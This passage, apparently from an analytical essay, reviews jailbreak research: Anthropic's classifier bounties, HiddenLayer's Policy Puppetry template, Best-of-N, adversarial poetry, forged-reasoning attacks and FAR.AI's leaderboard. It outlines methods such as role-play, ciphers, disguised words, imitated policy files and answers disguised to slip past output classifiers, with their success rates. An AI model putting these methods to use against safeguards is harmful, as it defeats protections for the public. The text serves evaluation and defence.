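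A later version was practical to use. It ran on a smaller model, had a longer list of permitted content and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It required 23.7 per cent more computing and raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Refusals rose more noticeably for harmless questions about chemistry. With the original, broader list of weapons, the same method refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

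### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with one question. Anthropic counted 339 participants, about 3,700 hours of work and more than 300,000 chats. The same number of people, 339, passed the first level, so the count seems to leave out anyone who failed it.

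The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants passed all eight levels. On 9 February, The Decoder (2025) quoted Jan Leike of Anthropic as saying that someone had broken through but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later judged that one of the four, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found one. Anthropic called Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak borderline because it needed changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last one. Valen Tagliabue, who finished first, and Andres Aldana passed with jailbreaks that did not qualify as universal. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total for the four entries.

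The most successful methods were ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for sensitive words, and prompt injection. Policy Puppetry, which HiddenLayer published ten weeks later, also uses two of these, role-play and disguised words.

The demonstration favoured the attackers in some ways. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have updated them or investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

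By Pliny's own account, a modified version of an old template got through about four levels on launch day, and then a fault in the interface let the same answer pass every remaining level. VentureBeat reported the same day that the bug had let Pliny and others advance without jailbreaking the model. Anthropic fixed it and invited people to carry on, but Pliny had to start again and asked what there was to gain. Pliny argued that the company was collecting attacks from the public without paying for them and should publish the data. On 5 February Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It did not release the data, and Pliny refused to take part.

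Pliny called the grader "very buggy", and Anthropic found that it had refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent on one question. But by the company's reckoning, only 0.26 per cent of submissions would have had a different result. A host of the podcast suggested that Anthropic had changed the rules by demanding one jailbreak for all eight levels, but VentureBeat's launch-day article already describes that requirement. Pliny's complaint about data is harder to dismiss, since jailbreaks from the company's bounty programme have been useful to its own research. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used some of them to show that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken.

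### Later classifiers and later claims

In Anthropic's later tests, the original design did less well than the first bounty had suggested. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every target question, after an average of 27 hours' work each. Some attacks scattered a request through harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier did not see.

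The researchers therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. To save money, they later added a first check by a classifier that uses less compute and passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, this first check is a probe, a very small classifier that takes almost no extra compute because it reads the main model's internal state.

| System | Effort by attackers | Detail required, compared with an unguarded model | Universal jailbreaks |
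|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, private bounty | About 4,700 hours | Half | 0 |
| Public demonstration | About 3,700 hours | Set by an automated grader | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Original design, tested again | 695,000 queries | Half | 4 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 queries | Half | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 queries | Similar | 0 in the bounty |
| Two stages with probes | Over 1,700 hours | Similar | 0 |

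The final system flags 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and costs about a fortieth as much to run as the first classifier that read both sides of the conversation. Its cost and refusal rate are clear improvements, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues also counted all serious jailbreaks, meaning those that answered more than five of the eight questions, including universal ones. They found 13 in the original design and 2 in its successor. The successor received fewer queries, and at the original rate they would have expected about 4, so the difference could be due to chance. For the last two zeros in the table, a jailbreak also had to produce answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, which is an easier standard for the defence than half the detail. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with much effort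 and automated tools.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the UK AI Security Institute has since built an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

Pliny and Anthropic had another dispute in June 2026, over Claude Fable 5. Shortly after the model's launch, Pliny claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and extracted its system prompt. Anthropic replied that the examples did not show a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* notes that neither side had disclosed all its technical details, and that disagreements about what counts as a jailbreak recur with every major release. This dispute was separate from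 the Amazon finding that led to the government's order.

On 24 July 2026 Pliny announced a technique said to work on all models, but withheld it despite having argued for open publication. Outsiders therefore cannot test the claim as they could test HiddenLayer's.

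## Which claims were new, and how they have held up

Some commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, objected to HiddenLayer's claim to novelty. In the thread *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*, one anonymous commenter called the technique a variant of a role-play trick more than four years old, and another called the report an advertorial for the company's product.

### Old parts in a new wrapper

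The first commenter was right about most of the template's parts. The template uses a policy format and role-play, forbids the usual wording of refusals, and disguises sensitive words. All of these except the policy format have clear precedents.

| Component | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Role-play | Nearly all the prompts that Liu's team studied in 2023 |
| Ban on the usual wording of refusals | An attack in *Jailbroken* (2023) |
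| Altered spelling | Also in *Jailbroken* |
| Claimed authority | "Privilege escalation" in some of the prompts that Liu's team studied |

Even the policy format resembles earlier techniques. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites work from 2024 on user messages that imitate system prompts. *PIG* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists JSON, a common format for structured data, among the formats that earlier jailbreaks had exploited. Neither example is a settings file that poses as the model's own policy, so HiddenLayer's wrapper seems to have been new, but it was a small step from earlier techniques.

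HiddenLayer answered the role-play objection in a webinar on 8 May 2025. According to an attendee's notes (*Policy Puppetry*, 2025), the company's staff said they had first developed the technique to attack AI agents, such as a tax adviser. They said role-play had only helped them find a universal jailbreak faster, and altered spelling had made it work on more models. Neither was needed to take over an application, they said, and their shortest version was 200 characters long.

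This is a good answer for prompt injection, since policy-like text alone had already worked on the healthcare chatbot. It doesn't fully answer the question for jailbreaks, because the template tested on the 21 models in the table used role-play. It also weakens the claim about transferability, since some of the template's success across models evidently came from a spelling trick that researchers had tested in 2023.

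The charge of advertising doesn't make the results false. Some of the Hacker News commenters tried the published prompts, with mixed success. One failed with DeepSeek's R1 and V3, while another got V3 to print what looked like its system prompt. The second commenter also got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to print an apparent system prompt, but the text changed a little with each attempt, which suggests the model was inventing at least part of it.

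### First since the instruction hierarchy

Microsoft's Skeleton Key came out after OpenAI's paper on the instruction hierarchy but a month before GPT-4o mini, the first model trained that way. It therefore counts against HiddenLayer's claim only if the period it covers starts with the paper.

Best-of-N jailbreaking is harder to reconcile with HiddenLayer's claim of novelty because GPT-4o mini was among its targets. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly altered each request, for example by scrambling letters and capitalising some of them, and kept trying new versions until the model gave a harmful answer. They tested 159 requests, with up to 10,000 versions of each, and checked apparent successes by hand. The method worked on 89 per cent of the requests with GPT-4o, 78 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at least half with each of the other six models, including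 models from Google and Meta.

HiddenLayer could fairly reply that Hughes and colleagues used a search procedure rather than a prompt that anyone can copy. When they reused a prompt that had worked, it produced a harmful answer only about 20 per cent of the time. HiddenLayer's claim to be first therefore holds up better for a single fixed template than for a "technique", the word it used.

Best-of-N also shows how much the number of attempts can matter. A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time, 100 altered versions succeeded on 41 per cent of the requests, and 10,000 on 78 per cent. Hughes and colleagues fitted such results with a power law:

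−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of versions tried, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. A curve through the two Claude figures gives a success rate of about 62 per cent at 1,000 attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the results follow a clean power law, but not that success rises with the number of attempts.

McCauley and colleagues had also written that existing bypasses were almost never transferable. The PIG study by Wang and colleagues gives this claim some support, but it also shows that transferable methods, though uncommon in 2025, did exist. It tested older methods on six models with requests for private information, such as bank account numbers. Translating the requests into other languages worked 98.6 per cent of the time on Mistral-7B and never on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5. But CodeChameleon, which disguises requests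 as programming tasks, worked 97 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 83 per cent on Claude 3.5 and at least 28 per cent on each of the other four. A system prompt that told the model to protect private data cut CodeChameleon's success rate to 60 per cent on GPT-4o and 11 per cent on Claude 3.5.

### Independent tests of the template

In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how often Policy Puppetry succeeds, as a baseline for their own attacks. They put 1,883 requests from five public benchmarks into HiddenLayer's published template and sent them to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open reasoning models from OpenAI. The table shows the percentage of successes, averaged over four automatic graders.

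| Benchmark | Requests | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| CatQA | 550 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 100 | 6.3 | 10.9 |

The template failed on nearly all requests outside HarmBench. The paper's text gives a success rate below 10 per cent, but this overlooks the HarmBench results. The difference may be because HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, which Hughes's team had left out of its own test. The measured success rate also depends on the grader. With the larger model on HarmBench, a search for refusal phrases counted 38.5 per cent of the answers as successes, while HarmBench's own classifier counted 11 per cent. Five people rated a sample of 40 of the smaller model's answers to JBB-Behaviors requests, and their average harm score for Policy Puppetry was zero.

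The results were higher on three other open reasoning models, ranging from 16 to 24 per cent on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, from 22 to 33 per cent on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and from 38 to 41 per cent on a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1. It is unclear what these percentages measure. The table's caption refers to harm scores, which rate how specific and harmful an answer is, but Chen and colleagues reuse one of the figures elsewhere as a success rate. If they are harm scores, the success rates were probably higher, as they were on gpt-oss. The table also has no results for the same requests without a jailbreak, so the models might have given some of these answers anyway.

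None of the five models is in HiddenLayer's table, so the tests cannot show whether the template worked in April 2025 on the 21 models listed there. OpenAI released gpt-oss more than three months after the report and could have trained it to refuse this template. Alternatively, the template may never have worked on these models. Chen's team used the standard version, whereas HiddenLayer had needed more complex wording for OpenAI's o1.

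The failure of one published prompt is also weak evidence against the method behind it. In FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expect exact copies of public prompts to become less effective because developers block them. They found it more useful to write a new prompt around the underlying mechanism. The tests do show that the published template is not universal on gpt-oss. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75 per cent of the requests in a field of harm, and the template didn't reach 30 per cent on any benchmark.

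It also remains unclear whether the template ever got past safeguard classifiers. McCauley and colleagues do not mention whether the two Claude models they tested had any. Anthropic's public demonstration used a specially protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so success against the ordinary version would not show that the template could beat that system. Zhu and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as models that Anthropic has protected with its Constitutional Classifiers, but all three came out after HiddenLayer's report. In the webinar, HiddenLayer's staff said that altered spelling can help to get past output classifiers. They also described tricking a medical chatbot that had a sentiment filter on its answers, which is a much weaker obstacle than a classifier trained on jailbreaks.

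A later claim of the same kind was better measured. In November 2025 the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed a paper on "adversarial poetry" in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*. The researchers wrote 20 harmful requests as poems, in English and Italian, and tried them on 25 models. The poems succeeded 62 per cent of the time on average, and over 90 per cent with some companies' models. The researchers also had a model turn 1,200 standard requests into verse, and these poems succeeded about 43 per cent of the time. They compared these results with those for the same requests in prose. Three models graded the responses, and the researchers checked the grading against human labels on a subset.

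The poetry researchers withheld their poems, a decision Schneier criticised, whereas HiddenLayer published its template. The poetry paper also calls its method "universal", although it reuses a style rather than a fixed text, and each poem contains its own request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a more standard approach, which tests a system on the same requests with and without known jailbreaks to measure its ordinary safety separately from its resistance to attack.

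### Why policy-like text might work

HiddenLayer's explanation was that models learn from their training data to obey policy-like text. The best evidence for something similar comes from Ye and colleagues, who studied how models tell where a piece of text comes from. They trained probes on models' internal states to detect the marks that separate the developer's text from the user's, an outside tool's and the model's own. They used the same web text under every mark, so the probes could not learn from its style. But on real conversations, the probes' readings followed the style of the text even when the marks were missing or wrong. The models seem to represent text that sounds like their own reasoning in much the same way as text marked as their own reasoning.

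Their attack adds forged reasoning to a harmful request. Across six OpenAI models and 313 requests, it succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, compared with at most 4 per cent for plain requests. Absurd arguments worked almost as often as plausible ones (60 against 63 per cent). Style mattered far more. The rewording described earlier left the argument intact but cut success from 61 to 10 per cent. The attack also worked more often when the probes registered the forgery more strongly as the model's own reasoning, with success rising from 9 per cent in the lowest group to 90 per cent in the highest.

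This makes it plausible that a user's text can gain authority by looking official. But unlike HiddenLayer's attack, this one imitates reasoning instead of policy and uses a second model to write a new forgery for each request. All six targets also come from one company.

A policy file relies on the authority of the system prompt, but the probes detected system text mainly by its position. Text near the start of the input registered most strongly as system text, and inserting system marks later made no difference. A policy file at the start of a user's message might therefore work partly because of its position. Testing this would require moving or rewording the policy file while leaving the rest of the template unchanged, which neither team did.

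### How hard it is to patch

In the webinar, HiddenLayer went further than "difficult to patch" and said developers could not, in practice, patch the weakness at all. Its staff argued that a company running its own model could block particular versions of the attack, but that retraining takes months and a new version of the attack would probably follow at once. Nobody can withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded, which is a strong point and applies to nine of the 21 models in HiddenLayer's table.

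FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 are the best evidence of what developers have achieved since. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, including role-play, text encodings, refusal suppression and policy impersonation. They combined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert, then tested them in stages on requests about weapons and cyberattacks, dropping weak attacks early. The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks they found and the estimated cost of finding one by random search.

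| Model | Random attacks | Expert attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Finding none in 1,000 random attacks doesn't prove that none exist. If 0.3 per cent of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The automatic graders also missed 24 per cent of the successes that human reviewers identified, so the counts for the weaker models may be too low.

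*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that every weakness found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. This goes against HiddenLayer's prediction in the webinar, at least for fixed prompts. Two companies blocked new combinations of familiar techniques as well as the exact texts that others had published. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, had been fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently. But progress was uneven. Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal jailbreaks for biology that experts had found in Grok 4.3, yet it did no better in the other four fields.

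The results are easier to reconcile with HiddenLayer's narrower claim that a model's own training is not enough. FAR.AI tested each company's whole system, so its results don't show how much protection came from refusal training and how much from the filters around the model. Its recommendations include a stronger instruction hierarchy and independent filters on inputs and outputs. HiddenLayer had also called for additional security tools, but FAR.AI found strong protection in systems that developers had built themselves, without customers adding a product like HiddenLayer's.

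FAR.AI left out attacks that keep adjusting to a model's responses, because they cost much more to run. One is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Zhu's team ran it against Anthropic's classifiers on three earlier Claude models, and it got 92 to 100 per cent of 25 harmful biology requests past them.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if it also makes the model's answers worse. Zhu and colleagues measured this loss by applying 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal score. Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 7.7 per cent when it had the most time to reason. Scores fell further on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions of recall. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps,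 a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40 per cent.

Policy Puppetry was not among the 28 jailbreaks tested, but the results suggest that HiddenLayer's 200-token version would probably do little damage to a capable model's answers, if it still got past the safeguards. The role-play and prompt-injection jailbreaks that the researchers picked out as examples lowered the score of every model above Haiku 4.5 by less than a tenth, and shorter jailbreaks generally lowered scores less than longer ones.
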